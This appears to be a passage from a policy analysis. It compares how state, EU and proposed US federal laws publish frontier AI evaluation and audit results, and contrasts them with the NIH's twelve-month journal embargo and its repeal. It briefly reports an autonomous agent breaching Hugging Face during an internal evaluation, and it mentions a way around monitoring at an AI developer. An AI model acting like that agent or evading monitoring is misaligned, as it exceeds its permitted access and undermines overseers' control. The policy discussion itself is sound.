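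The audit mainly checks whether the company followed its own published safety plan. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists what the report must address: substantial compliance or material deviations, internal controls and governance, the method, and any conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that followed a weak plan. The audit may discuss model evaluations, but it does not replace publishing them.

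Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer must keep the unredacted version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The public can wait much longer than 30 days, because the 30 days begin only when the auditor delivers the report. If a developer launches a model on the first day of an audited year and the auditor delivers the report on the last day, the public may not read about the model until 395 days after launch. R&D World cited a median of one frontier release every 49 days. At that pace, the developer would have released about eight newer models in the meantime. Most of the delay comes from the annual cycle. The delay matters less for findings about management, since a company with poor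 internal controls in January probably still has some of the same problems in December.

The developer redacts the report before sending it to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to DLA Piper (2026). Officials therefore don't automatically see more than the public does. If they suspect that a company has redacted an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, they have to seek the original. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the explanation can also be incomplete.

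### The European Union's confidential model reports

The EU's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to pose if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

Under the Code, a developer writes a model report before putting a model on the European market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report.

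The public is entitled to much less. Developers publish a summarized version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove material that would undermine safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no deadline for the summary, and the developer first judges whether one is necessary. The AI Act also binds the AI Office to confidentiality and sets no date for making a full model report public.

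European officials may therefore know much more than the public does, while California officials know little more than the public about a model on sale. The difference is smaller in practice than in law, because anyone can read a model card that a developer publishes for California.

| Law | Evaluation or audit result | What officials receive | What the public sees | When | Who redacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
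| California SB 53 | Developer's own risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summary of assessments and results | At or before deployment; never for internal use | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer's own risk assessments | Confidential risk summaries, sent to a new state office | Summary of assessments | At or before deployment | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's assessments, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | Redacted audit report | Summary of assessments; summary and redacted copy of audit | At or before deployment; audit within 30 days of receipt | Developer |
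| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer's model report | Full model report | Summary, if needed to address systemic risk | No deadline | Developer, for the public version |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus behind laws of this kind, focused on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks describe what a company will test and what it will do about a bad result, but they don't include the results. Agreement is easier to reach on publishing plans than on publishing results because plans don't reveal weaknesses or embarrass anyone.

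### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Its disclosure rules would be the most detailed of any American law or bill so far. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size and places the heaviest duties on "very large" ones, which over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

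Those companies would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether a developer is controlling catastrophic risk adequately. Large developers in general would also need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. These duties would produce six kinds of document, each with different rules.

| Document | Who in government receives it | What becomes public |
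|---|---|---|
| Developer's transparency report on a model | Commerce gets an unredacted copy if the developer redacts | The report, at or before deployment |
| Developer's quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Commerce, confidentially | Nothing required |
| Outside auditor's annual compliance report | Commerce and attorneys general, redacted | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days |
| Verification organization's assessment, at least every six months | Commerce, in full and at the same time as the developer | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days |
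| Developer's response to that assessment, with the verifier's opinion of it | Commerce, within 30 days | Nothing required |
| Verification organization's supplemental report when a past finding no longer holds | Commerce, within seven days of that judgment | Nothing required |

The bill improves on Illinois's approach by sending the verification organization's report directly to the Commerce Department, before the developer can edit it. The assessments also cover risks from internal use, so the public version could include information about models that a company never releases, which California's law does not provide.

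The 30 days before publication work as a short delay for repairs. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out the recommended fixes, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, so the exchange can finish before publication. But the bill doesn't require the developer to publish the verifier's judgment. Readers would see the recommended fixes, unless the developer had redacted them, and would have no right to know whether the verifier thought the company's response was adequate.

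The lack of a duty to publish supplemental reports is more serious. If a verifier decides that a model is no longer acceptably safe, it must report this to Commerce and the developer within seven days, but only the regular assessments must be published. A developer could therefore leave a favorable report on its website while both it and the government knew that the finding was out of date. If the verifier changed its conclusion just after a regular assessment, the next one might be six months away, with another 30 days before publication. The public would then spend about seven months relying on a conclusion the verifier had withdrawn, which is worse than having no report. If there is an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the duty to publish still covers only regular assessments.

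Transparency reports have their own exception. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons may defer its report until it first deploys the model without those obligations, if it sends the report to Commerce in the meantime. Early access for trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 might qualify. Publication therefore depends on an event that the developer largely controls. If the developer only ever offers the model to vetted customers under secrecy agreements, it never has to publish the report.

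The bill leaves the most room for dispute over redaction. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They may also protect their own "risk-prevention mechanisms". This is understandable, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But the whole purpose of the assessment is to judge whether those mechanisms work, so a developer that read the phrase broadly could black out most of the report. Redactions from these assessments must, however, go no further than is "reasonably necessary".

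The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can ask Commerce to review a redaction, and Commerce has 30 days to decide. Customers, researchers and journalists cannot request a review. The provision sets no deadline for a developer to restore a passage it should not have removed. However, Commerce will have the full report, so it can judge a redaction in a way that Illinois officials initially cannot.

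The bill would also prevent the public from getting the full text through a records request. It would exempt assessment reports and supporting materials that Commerce receives under the verification rules from the Freedom of Information Act, with no expiry date. Protect Democracy is using that act to seek the federal testing framework, but a similar request for one of these reports would fail, however old the report was.

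Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, however, a developer would report a critical safety incident to Commerce confidentially within 72 hours, and Commerce would give Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information. The developer would still decide whether to tell the public about an incident, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face breach.

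The public might also wait about 25 months after enactment for the first verification reports, even if Commerce issued a license on the day it finished the licensing rules. Commerce would have 180 days to write those rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first license to hire a verifier. The verifier could take six months to complete its first assessment, and publication could take another 30 days.

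On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the text to follow, according to her news release on Targeted News Service. The main change for disclosure is that the update would preempt only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reported, so a state probably could not have required the release of full audits after two years. The update should leave room for a stronger state publication rule, although a developer could argue in court that releasing sensitive reports protects nobody.

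What the public would see appears to have changed less. The sponsors' July summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), described publication of the redacted audit report but no later release of the full one.

### Other federal proposals

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with the revised FRONTIER Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison covers who would test models and who could block them, but not publication of the test results.

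MONITOR would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Customers would know that any model on sale had passed, but not whether it passed easily or barely, or what conditions officials attached. The public might not learn of a refusal unless the law required disclosure. Approval therefore makes publishing the results seem less urgent, but without them buyers have little basis for comparing two approved models.

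The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verification organizations instead. This difference could affect disclosure even if the bills didn't mention disclosure. Reports that federal employees write are generally federal records, so people could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to the usual exemptions for trade secrets and classified material. A private verifier's working papers are harder for the public to get unless an agency obtains them.

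Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills. They see its timing as its biggest problem, since most measures would start only after 18 months. At the recent pace, a leading lab would release about 11 frontier models in that time.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without taking part. The department would give each participant a formal report on the likelihood of serious incidents and send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight. The bill has no provision for publishing the reports, and some of the testing would be classified. Its sponsors seem to have seen Congress, rather than customers, as the main audience.

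| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Who receives the full result | What the public sees, and when | Who redacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Outside auditors and licensed verification organizations | Developer; Commerce for verification reports | Summary of model tests at deployment; redacted audits and assessments within 30 days | Developer, with review by Commerce of assessments |
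| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Not covered in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Not covered there | Not covered there |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The evaluators hold their own results | Not covered there | Not covered there |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy program | The department and the developer | No duty to publish test reports | No public version to redact |

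Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", according to Broadband Breakfast. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, so the auditors could have findings well before Congress decides who may read them.

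Developers have supported some disclosure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. A duty to publish every result, including bad ones, would require more of companies than disclosing methods and plans.

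### No date for the full report

None of the four enacted laws requires a developer or an agency to release a full evaluation report after a fixed delay. Neither does the July text of the FRONTIER Act or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and Hashim and colleagues mention no such rule in MONITOR or SAFE. The closest rule is the 30-day limit in Illinois and in FRONTIER, but it applies to a summary and a redacted copy, and the redacted passages remain secret after the 30 days.

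The longest period set in any of these laws and bills is for keeping records. Illinois requires a developer to keep the full audit for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, and FRONTIER would require verification reports to be kept for at least five years. These provisions preserve evidence for an investigation. When the period ends, the developer doesn't have to publish the document and may destroy it.

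Legislators may never have considered fixed release dates as an alternative to redaction. Redaction is familiar and lets a developer protect a secret without anyone having to predict how long the secret will matter. To set a release date, someone would have to make that prediction, and someone else would probably have to hear appeals.

### What the usual pattern gains and loses

A summary published promptly reaches people while they are still choosing whether to use the model, which is a large advantage over delaying the whole report for a fixed period. A one-year embargo would lose most of the benefit of publication at either rate of decay considered earlier, and a headline finding is rarely harmful enough to justify that. Most buyers would be worse off if a legislature replaced launch-day summaries with full reports a year later.

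Indefinite confidentiality also suits material that needs lasting protection, such as test questions or a detailed account of how someone might make a pathogen. If confidentiality expired on a fixed date, an official would have to remember to extend it, and material released because the official forgot could not be made secret again.

The pattern works worst for material that is sensitive at first but harmless later, such as a description of a flaw that the developer has since repaired or an account of training methods that every competitor now uses. In the earlier worked example, even a one-year delay left a net value of 24, whereas permanent secrecy gives zero, so a release date that is much too late is still better than none. The argument for a date therefore depends on separating this material from material that stays dangerous.

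Under all these laws, the developer writes the summary. A reader can't tell whether "some deficiencies in monitoring" refers to a missing log file or to a way around the monitoring like the one METR's researcher found at Anthropic. If the full report had to be published a year later, the developer would know that readers could eventually compare the two. The delayed report might be more useful for keeping the summary honest than for informing readers, few of whom would care about a model that old.

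The FRONTIER bill forbids knowingly inaccurate statements in a developer's transparency report and forbids verification organizations from misrepresenting their findings. However, its sections on audits and assessments contain no similar rule for the high-level summary a developer writes of someone else's report. Readers can check that summary against the accompanying redacted copy of the report, but only if the relevant passage has not been redacted.

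Outsiders also need details to judge the evaluators. Under FRONTIER, a very large developer would choose its own verifier from the licensed organizations, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, possible loss of a license, and a yearly Government Accountability Office report on whether the verifiers are independent. Researchers who could read old reports in full might notice that one organization used easier tests than another, or that it missed a weakness that later caused an incident. These problems would be much harder to notice if the important methods were blacked out.

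The main drawback of adding a later release is that auditors and employees would be less candid, even under a mandate. An auditor who knows that a report will become public may leave out tentative suspicions. FRONTIER would entitle verifiers to unredacted records and access to staff, but no law can make employees volunteer their concerns. The effect would probably be larger with a six-month delay than with a five-year one, because employees who expect to leave before the release have less to fear. After five years, though, most of the remaining readers would be historians, and the customers who relied on the original summary would have switched to newer models long before.

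## Journal articles from publicly funded research: the twelve-month delay and publishers' revenue

For 17 years from 2008, researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, had to make their journal articles free to read within 12 months of publication. The AI laws set no such deadline for making a full document public. Other agencies later adopted rules similar to the NIH's. The government has since abolished the delay, so there is evidence about both having an embargo and ending one. Most of the argument has been about money, because the delay existed to protect publishers' sales.

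### The bargain behind the delay

A researcher with a federal grant submits a manuscript to a journal, and other researchers review it, usually without pay. The publisher organizes the review, edits the text and puts it online. Under the subscription model, it recovers its costs by selling access, mostly to university libraries. Universities charge part of the bill to federal grants as overhead, so taxpayers help pay for access to research they have already funded.

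Publishers feared that libraries would stop subscribing if articles were free immediately. The embargo was a compromise that gave the publisher up to a year of exclusive sales before a free copy appeared in a public archive. That copy is usually the accepted manuscript, which has the text after peer review but not the publisher's formatting. The publisher continues to sell the final version.

The twelve-month delay runs from journal publication, and release is the default. Unusually, the delayed articles are not secret. Anyone at a subscribing university or company can read them on the first day, and other people can often buy a single copy. Scientists could check a result and build on it during the embargo year, while patients, small firms, and doctors without a university library waited.

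*Economic Landscape of Federal Public Access Policy* (2022), an analysis by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, reports that publishers take in roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per article. Outside estimates put the cost of producing an article at $200 to $1,000, with selective journals at the high end. Adding a manuscript to a free archive can cost as little as $15. These figures are approximate because publishers keep their actual costs confidential.

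### From twelve months to none

NIH asked for free copies of articles in 2005 and made them compulsory in 2008, according to *Funders open access mandates* (2026). The White House extended the approach to other large research agencies in 2013. In 2022, it told all agencies to end the delay.

| Date | Rule | Who it covered | Longest delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | NIH mandate | NIH-funded researchers | 12 months |
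| February 2013 | White House memorandum | Agencies spending over $100 million a year on research and development | 12 months |
| August 2022 | White House memorandum | All agencies that fund research and development | None, with policies in force by the end of 2025 |
| July 1, 2025 | New NIH policy | NIH-funded articles accepted from that date | None |

NIH planned to end its embargo in December 2025 but brought the date forward. *Federal Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked nine agencies and found that seven had updated plans or policies in effect by December 2025. The Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were still drafting theirs. The gaps at the other seven were mostly about reuse. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture had not fully explained what readers may do with an article beyond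 reading it.

When OSTP issued the 2022 memorandum, it told Congress that the change was "unlikely to cause significant market disturbance". Publishers had been predicting the opposite for years, and both sides had some evidence.

### What librarians said they would do

Part of the publishers' case was a 2012 survey by Linda Bennett, *The Potential Effect of Making Journals Free After a Six Month Embargo*, which two publishers' associations commissioned. She asked libraries whether they would keep subscribing if most journal content became free within six months, and 210 replied. For science, technology and medicine, 56% said they would keep all their subscriptions, 34% would cancel some and 10% would cancel all. For the arts, humanities and social sciences, 35% would keep all their subscriptions and 23% would cancel all.

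These are stated intentions, and a librarian can state one without acting on it. Libraries also negotiate with publishers every few years, which gives them a reason to sound ready to cancel. Cancelling is harder in practice, because professors complain when a journal disappears and large publishers sell titles in bundles that are awkward to break up.

The survey question also described a much bigger change than any American rule, with most of a journal's content becoming free. OSTP estimated that federal money supports only 16% to 18% of the research in scholarly publications, so a library that cancelled an average journal because of the federal rule would lose prompt access to more than four-fifths of its articles. The federally funded share is higher in some biomedical journals, and the survey may be a better guide to those. The survey did at least show that librarians considered free copies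 a possible substitute for subscriptions.

### What downloads can and cannot show

Phil Davis's *Journal Usage Half-Life* (2013), which American publishers funded, used download records from 2,812 journals at 13 publishers. It measured each journal's usage half-life, which is the median age of the articles people download from it. Only 3% of the journals had a half-life of 12 months or less. Half-lives were shortest in the health sciences, where more than half of the journals had one longer than two years. In mathematics and the humanities, more than half had one longer than four years.

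Publishers concluded that 12 months was too short. If a journal publishes at a steady rate and interest in each article decays exponentially with a half-life of three years, articles less than a year old account for only 21% of downloads. The embargo leaves the other 79% exposed to competition from free copies.

But a half-life measures demand for old articles, and a publisher loses a subscription only if several other things happen, any of which may not. Readers have to find the free copy and accept a manuscript in place of the final version. The library has to notice that they no longer use the journal, then decide that it can do without the newest articles and all the articles that no funder requires to be free.

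Davis's data are some evidence that readers often used the publisher's version even when a free copy existed. By 2013 the NIH mandate had been running for five years, so many of the older biomedical articles in the sample already had free copies, but people were still downloading old articles from the publishers' websites. Some of them probably didn't know about the free copy, and others worked at universities where the publisher's version was just as easy to open.

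Researchers have also tested directly whether free copies draw readers away, with conflicting results. PEER, a project the European Union funded from 2008 to 2012, placed manuscripts from 241 journals in public repositories. In a randomized comparison, downloads from the publishers' own sites rose by about 11% for articles with a repository copy, probably because the repositories made the articles easier to find through search engines.

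Davis found the reverse in a 2013 study of 14 biomedical journals run by scholarly societies. When NIH-funded manuscripts became free in PubMed Central, NIH's archive, readers opened the web versions on the journals' sites 21% less often and downloaded about 14% fewer PDFs from them. The two findings are compatible because PubMed Central is linked to the search engine that most medical researchers use, whereas PEER's repositories were little known. The PubMed Central result is more relevant to NIH's policy, although it is not from a randomized trial.

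Neither study measured revenue. Libraries consider the cost per download when they renew, so a lasting 14% to 21% fall in downloads for part of a journal's content could eventually affect revenue, but it could also be too small for anyone to act on.

### Cancellations and the problem of zero

Data on actual subscription losses would be the best evidence, but very little is available. Few publishers are publicly traded, and OSTP noted that many libraries sign agreements not to reveal contract terms. OSTP also noted that publishers' revenues had grown faster than inflation over the previous decade, while the 12-month rule was in force. That growth makes a collapse implausible, but revenue might have grown even faster without the rule, and price increases can hide cancellations.

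The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, made its articles free online in the early 2000s, lost about a third of its subscribers within a few years, and went back to charging. In some subfields of physics, researchers had long posted nearly all papers on a free server before publication, but when Alma Swan asked two large physics publishers about this in 2005, neither could identify any subscriptions it had lost as a result. The *Annals* gave away everything in one place and in its final form, while the physicists posted manuscripts on a separate site and their libraries kept buying the journals. This suggests that the form and completeness of the free copy matter as well as its timing.

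Publishers reasonably argue that the reassuring evidence from 12-month embargoes is a poor guide to what would happen with no embargo. Under the old rule, a library that cancelled its subscription made its researchers wait a year for funded articles, which few active researchers would accept, but with no embargo they would not have to wait at all. Revenue could therefore hold steady as the delay falls from 24 months to 12 and still drop sharply somewhere between 12 months and zero. Several publishers made this argument to GAO's auditors, saying that libraries had paid for access during the embargo and would not pay for articles that were already free.

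The reply is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the half-life argument. Libraries want both new and old articles, and publishers may be right to worry about both kinds of demand, but the same subscription can't depend mostly on both. If libraries pay mainly for the newest articles, heavy use of old ones never threatened subscriptions, and a 12-month embargo was probably long enough. If they pay mainly for the archive, most of its publicly funded part was already free after a year, and losing the remaining 12 months of exclusivity should matter less.

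There is some evidence about removing the delay entirely. OSTP cited a 2019 press report that SAGE, a large publisher, had seen no sign that zero-month embargoes hurt subscriptions. One commercial publisher told GAO that it lets authors publish in its subscription journals and post a free manuscript immediately. It said this works only because larger publishers do not do the same, and that it would start charging authors if enough of the literature became free. A nonprofit publisher expected its libraries to keep subscribing. OSTP also relied on the pandemic, when more than 50 publishers and societies made their COVID-19 articles free. That is weak evidence about subscriptions because the articles were a small part of what libraries buy, the circumstances were exceptional, and two-thirds of the articles left PubMed Central after the special licenses expired in May 2023.

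### The government's estimates

OSTP's best-known figure is a cost to taxpayers of $390 million to $789 million a year. The low end is 195,000 federally funded articles at $2,000 each, and the high end is 263,000 articles at $3,000 each. OSTP estimated the number of articles by taking two counts of American publications for 2020 and assuming that the government had funded 42% of each.

The 42% figure is doubtful because the same document earlier uses it for a different quantity, the share of federal research money that goes to universities. OSTP separately estimates that federal agencies pay for about 40% of American basic research, so any error may not have changed the answer much.

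A bigger problem is that the calculation has no baseline. It multiplies the number of federally funded articles by the usual revenue per article, whether or not the embargo continues, so it can't show how much ending the delay would add. OSTP listed higher author fees among the possible costs but did not estimate them, and it based its judgment that benefits would "greatly exceed costs" on studies of the value of research in general. Consultancies such as Delta Think also model the journal market in scenarios. A scenario can show what happens to revenue if a given share of articles moves to paid publication, but someone has to supply that share as an input.

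GAO's estimates include a before-and-after comparison. Its auditors applied average author fees for 2024 to the nine agencies' publications. Those fees were about $3,025 in fully open journals and $4,072 in subscription journals that charge to make individual articles open access.

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP, 2022 | All federally funded articles at typical revenue per article | $390 million to $789 million |
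| OSTP, 2023 | Publishing costs, 2016 to 2021 | $272 million to $378 million |
| OSTP, 2024 | Publication charges, 2016 to 2022 | $135 million to $408 million |
| GAO, 2024 spending | Fees for the nine agencies' articles | About $295 million |
| GAO, 2024 if every article had carried a fee | The same agencies | $607 million to $715 million |
| GAO projection for 2026 to 2030 | The same agencies, in 2024 dollars | $582 million to $937 million |

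OSTP's original range is close to what GAO thinks agencies would pay if every article carried a fee. OSTP fairly called the amount small, at less than half a percent of research spending, but Congress could not tell from OSTP's estimate that spending on fees might double.

GAO's projection is $3 billion to $4.5 billion over five years. It assumes that publishers do what they told the auditors they would do, and that prices and publication counts follow past trends. Like the 2012 library survey, it depends on the stated intentions of people with an interest in the result. A publisher that wants to charge fees has an incentive to describe them as unavoidable. Unlike the intentions reported in the survey, however, publishers' intentions can now be seen in their price lists.

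GAO also found that OSTP's 2024 report partially met three of five standard elements of an economic analysis and did not meet the other two, mainly because it described past trends without comparing the new policy to any alternative.

### Zero on paper, ten weeks in practice

Articles have become free to read sooner since July 2025, but very few are free on the day of publication. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (Wang, 2026) compared 1,880 NIH-funded articles from the first four months of 2026 with 1,880 from the same months of 2025. It then compared the change between the two years with the change among articles in the same journals that had no listed federal support. This removes trends that affected both groups, provided that access to both would otherwise have changed similarly, as it had between 2024 and 2025.

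On publication day, 0.1% of the NIH-funded articles from 2026 were in PubMed Central, and four months later 68% were. The policy added about 19 percentage points to the share available after four months, 7 points after 30 days, and 0.3 points after a week, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using a different date field in the archive's records raises the one-week effect to about 6 points and leaves the four-month effect unchanged.

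Most of the remaining delay comes from paperwork. A manuscript reaches the archive when an author or publisher submits it, which NIH asks them to do when the journal accepts the article. The median author manuscript arrived 72 days after acceptance, usually about nine weeks after the journal had published the article. NIH checks compliance when grantees file their progress reports, so a late submission has no immediate consequence. Among manuscripts that had gone live, the median wait fell from 374 days to 70, but the policy allows no delay.

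The PEER project had the same difficulty more than a decade earlier. It invited about 11,800 authors to deposit their manuscripts themselves, and 170 did.

The slow deposits also mean that publishers' fear of losing subscriptions when articles are free immediately remains untested. A library that cancelled in early 2026 would have left its researchers waiting weeks for most NIH-funded articles, and a third were still missing from the archive after four months. If subscriptions hold up over the next few years, publishers can fairly say that there was still an embargo in practice.

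### The bill moves to authors and funders

Without waiting to see whether libraries would cancel subscriptions, almost all the commercial publishers that GAO interviewed said they would offer federally funded authors only options that carry a fee. If an author's funder allows no embargo, *Nature*'s website directs the author to paid open access. In STAT's *Open-access fees keep NIH-funded research from public* (2026), a Johns Hopkins researcher said it cost nothing to publish a clinical trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 and $12,850 to publish another NIH-funded study there in 2026.

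Authors can in principle avoid this by publishing in a journal that lets them deposit the manuscript immediately and for free. Shaw (2026) warns in *Ready to Publish?*, a guide for researchers at Northwestern University's medical school, that such journals are "relatively uncommon". An author who wants to publish in a particular journal may therefore have to choose between paying and breaking federal policy.

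NIH maintains that nobody has to pay to comply with its public access policy. The Upstream essay *Cost of Confusion* calls it a myth that the policy forces authors to pay, because publishers choose to charge the fees. Ryus, King and Melnick (2026), in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, point to a legal basis for this view. Standard grant terms give the government an irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the work it funds, which should protect an author's deposit regardless of the journal's policy. But the government has rarely asserted that right, and *Public Access, Open Access, and the Need for NIH Governance* (2026), a viewpoint in a medical journal, criticizes NIH for not publicly defending its position against publishers.

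Upstream is right about what the rule requires, but the distinction is little help to a young scientist who needs a paper in a prestigious journal. The publisher decides what it will accept, and NIH flags the author for noncompliance. According to R&D World, NIH also bars grantees from using their grants to pay fees that a publisher charges only because the manuscript falls under the policy. An author could therefore owe a fee because of the policy and have to pay it with other money.

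The burden is uneven because, as Ryus and colleagues note, one NIH-funded author is enough to bring a paper under the policy. A study with little or no NIH money of its own can therefore be covered because one author is a trainee on an NIH fellowship, and training awards provide little or nothing for fees.

The policy is too recent to show up in global spending. In *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access*, Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026) estimate that author fees rose from $0.9 billion in 2019 to $3.7 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation. They multiplied each journal's listed fee by its number of open articles. This method overstates the total because it ignores discounts and waivers; one comparison they cite found list prices about 20% above what institutions paid.

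Their annual figures imply growth of about 17% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, so there was no sudden jump in the year the NIH policy began. Fees for single open articles in subscription journals, where an effect should appear first, grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. But most articles published in 2025 were probably accepted before the policy began in July, and NIH is one of many funders. The 2026 figures will be a better test. Author fees were already growing quickly long before the embargo ended, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the increase GAO projects to the policy.

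European experience suggests that savings by libraries would not offset higher payments by funders. GAO describes a study commissioned by cOAlition S, a group of research funders that had demanded immediate open access. The study found that the main effect of this demand was more articles in subscription journals that also charge authors, and that institutions paid such journals twice, to read and to publish. The group stopped paying those journals' author fees in 2025. In July of that year, NIH made the same complaint about one publishing group, which reportedly received over $2 million a year from the agency in subscriptions and tens of millions more in author fees.

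The federal government is now trying to limit author fees, without much coordination. NIH announced a cap on the fees that grants could cover and proposed five versions of it. The agency received over 900 comments and has not chosen a version. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broader rule that would bar grants from paying author fees unless a law required it or an agency approved the individual case, as Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026) explains. The same proposal would stop universities from recovering the cost of journal subscriptions, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Proposed Uniform Guidance Revisions Would Eliminate Journal Subscriptions and APCs* (2026).

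The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) reports that Congress has barred the budget office from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that other agencies have begun copying parts of it anyway. If the rule takes effect while the zero embargo remains, researchers will have to publish openly at once, often for a fee that they can't pay with grant money. Publishers might then lower their prices or accept free deposits, or authors might miss the deadline, as many already do.

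NIH is also seeking a way to make results public without waiting for journals. On December 3, 2026, its director announced a coming draft policy under which all NIH-supported researchers would share results on preprint servers, which host manuscripts before peer review (NIH, 2026). In *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, Marcum (2026), an advocate of preprints, expects the policy to require posting when an author submits to a journal. The public would then see results months before publication instead of months after, but without peer review, which is a real drawback in medicine.

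### What earlier access bought

The benefit of ending the delay is harder to measure than the fees. GAO found that freely available NIH-funded articles received 37% more citations than paywalled ones, after adjusting for field, and that free articles funded by the Department of Energy had 31% more views. Some of the difference must come from selection, because authors are more willing to pay a fee for their best work and well-funded groups can afford more fees. The figures also compare free articles with paywalled ones, so they do not isolate the benefit of getting an article twelve months sooner.

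Wider access may also expose mistakes sooner. GAO cites a study of biochemistry journals in which publishers retracted flawed articles about three and a half months faster when the articles were open. But earning a fee for each article gives publishers an incentive to accept more of them, which subscriptions did not. One large American publisher bought a company with more than 200 open access journals in 2021, then found that fraudulent outside editors had let in fake papers. It retracted more than 11,000 articles and closed 19 journals. GAO notes that open journals do not inherently have lower standards, and most of them have had no such scandal.

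### What carries over to AI evaluations

The publishers' argument about revenue mostly does not apply to AI evaluations. Publishers sell the article itself, so a free copy competes with it whatever the article says. An AI evaluation is a by-product, and releasing it may win customers for the model if the result is good or lose them if it is bad. Surveys of librarians can't be used to predict this effect. A developer also doesn't need a period of exclusive sales to recover the cost of a safety test, whereas a publisher arguably needs one for an article.

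An evaluator that sold reports to subscribers could, like journal publishers, lose revenue if its reports were immediately free. The verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act would not face that risk, because the developer hires them and pays whether or not anyone reads the results. Their arrangement is more like a journal charging authors to publish, which also creates a temptation to please whoever is paying.

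The twelve-month delay for journal articles is a poor precedent for how long to delay AI evaluation results. In a journal with a three-year half-life, about a fifth of an article's use falls within the first year, and subscribers can read the article throughout. For an AI model whose traffic halves every six weeks, a year's delay would cover nearly all of the result's useful life, and outside experts would usually have no access during that time.

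The experience with deposits is more useful. After NIH abolished its 12-month delay, a 10-week delay took its place, because NIH left the last step to busy people and checked on them long afterward. The state AI laws avoid part of this problem by tying a developer's report to the launch, which the developer is unlikely to forget. A rule that required an agency to post an evaluation some months after receiving it would be more vulnerable to it. Such an agency could follow Wang's advice to research agencies, which is to count the days until the public can read the document and to try having the submission start automatically at an event that will happen anyway.

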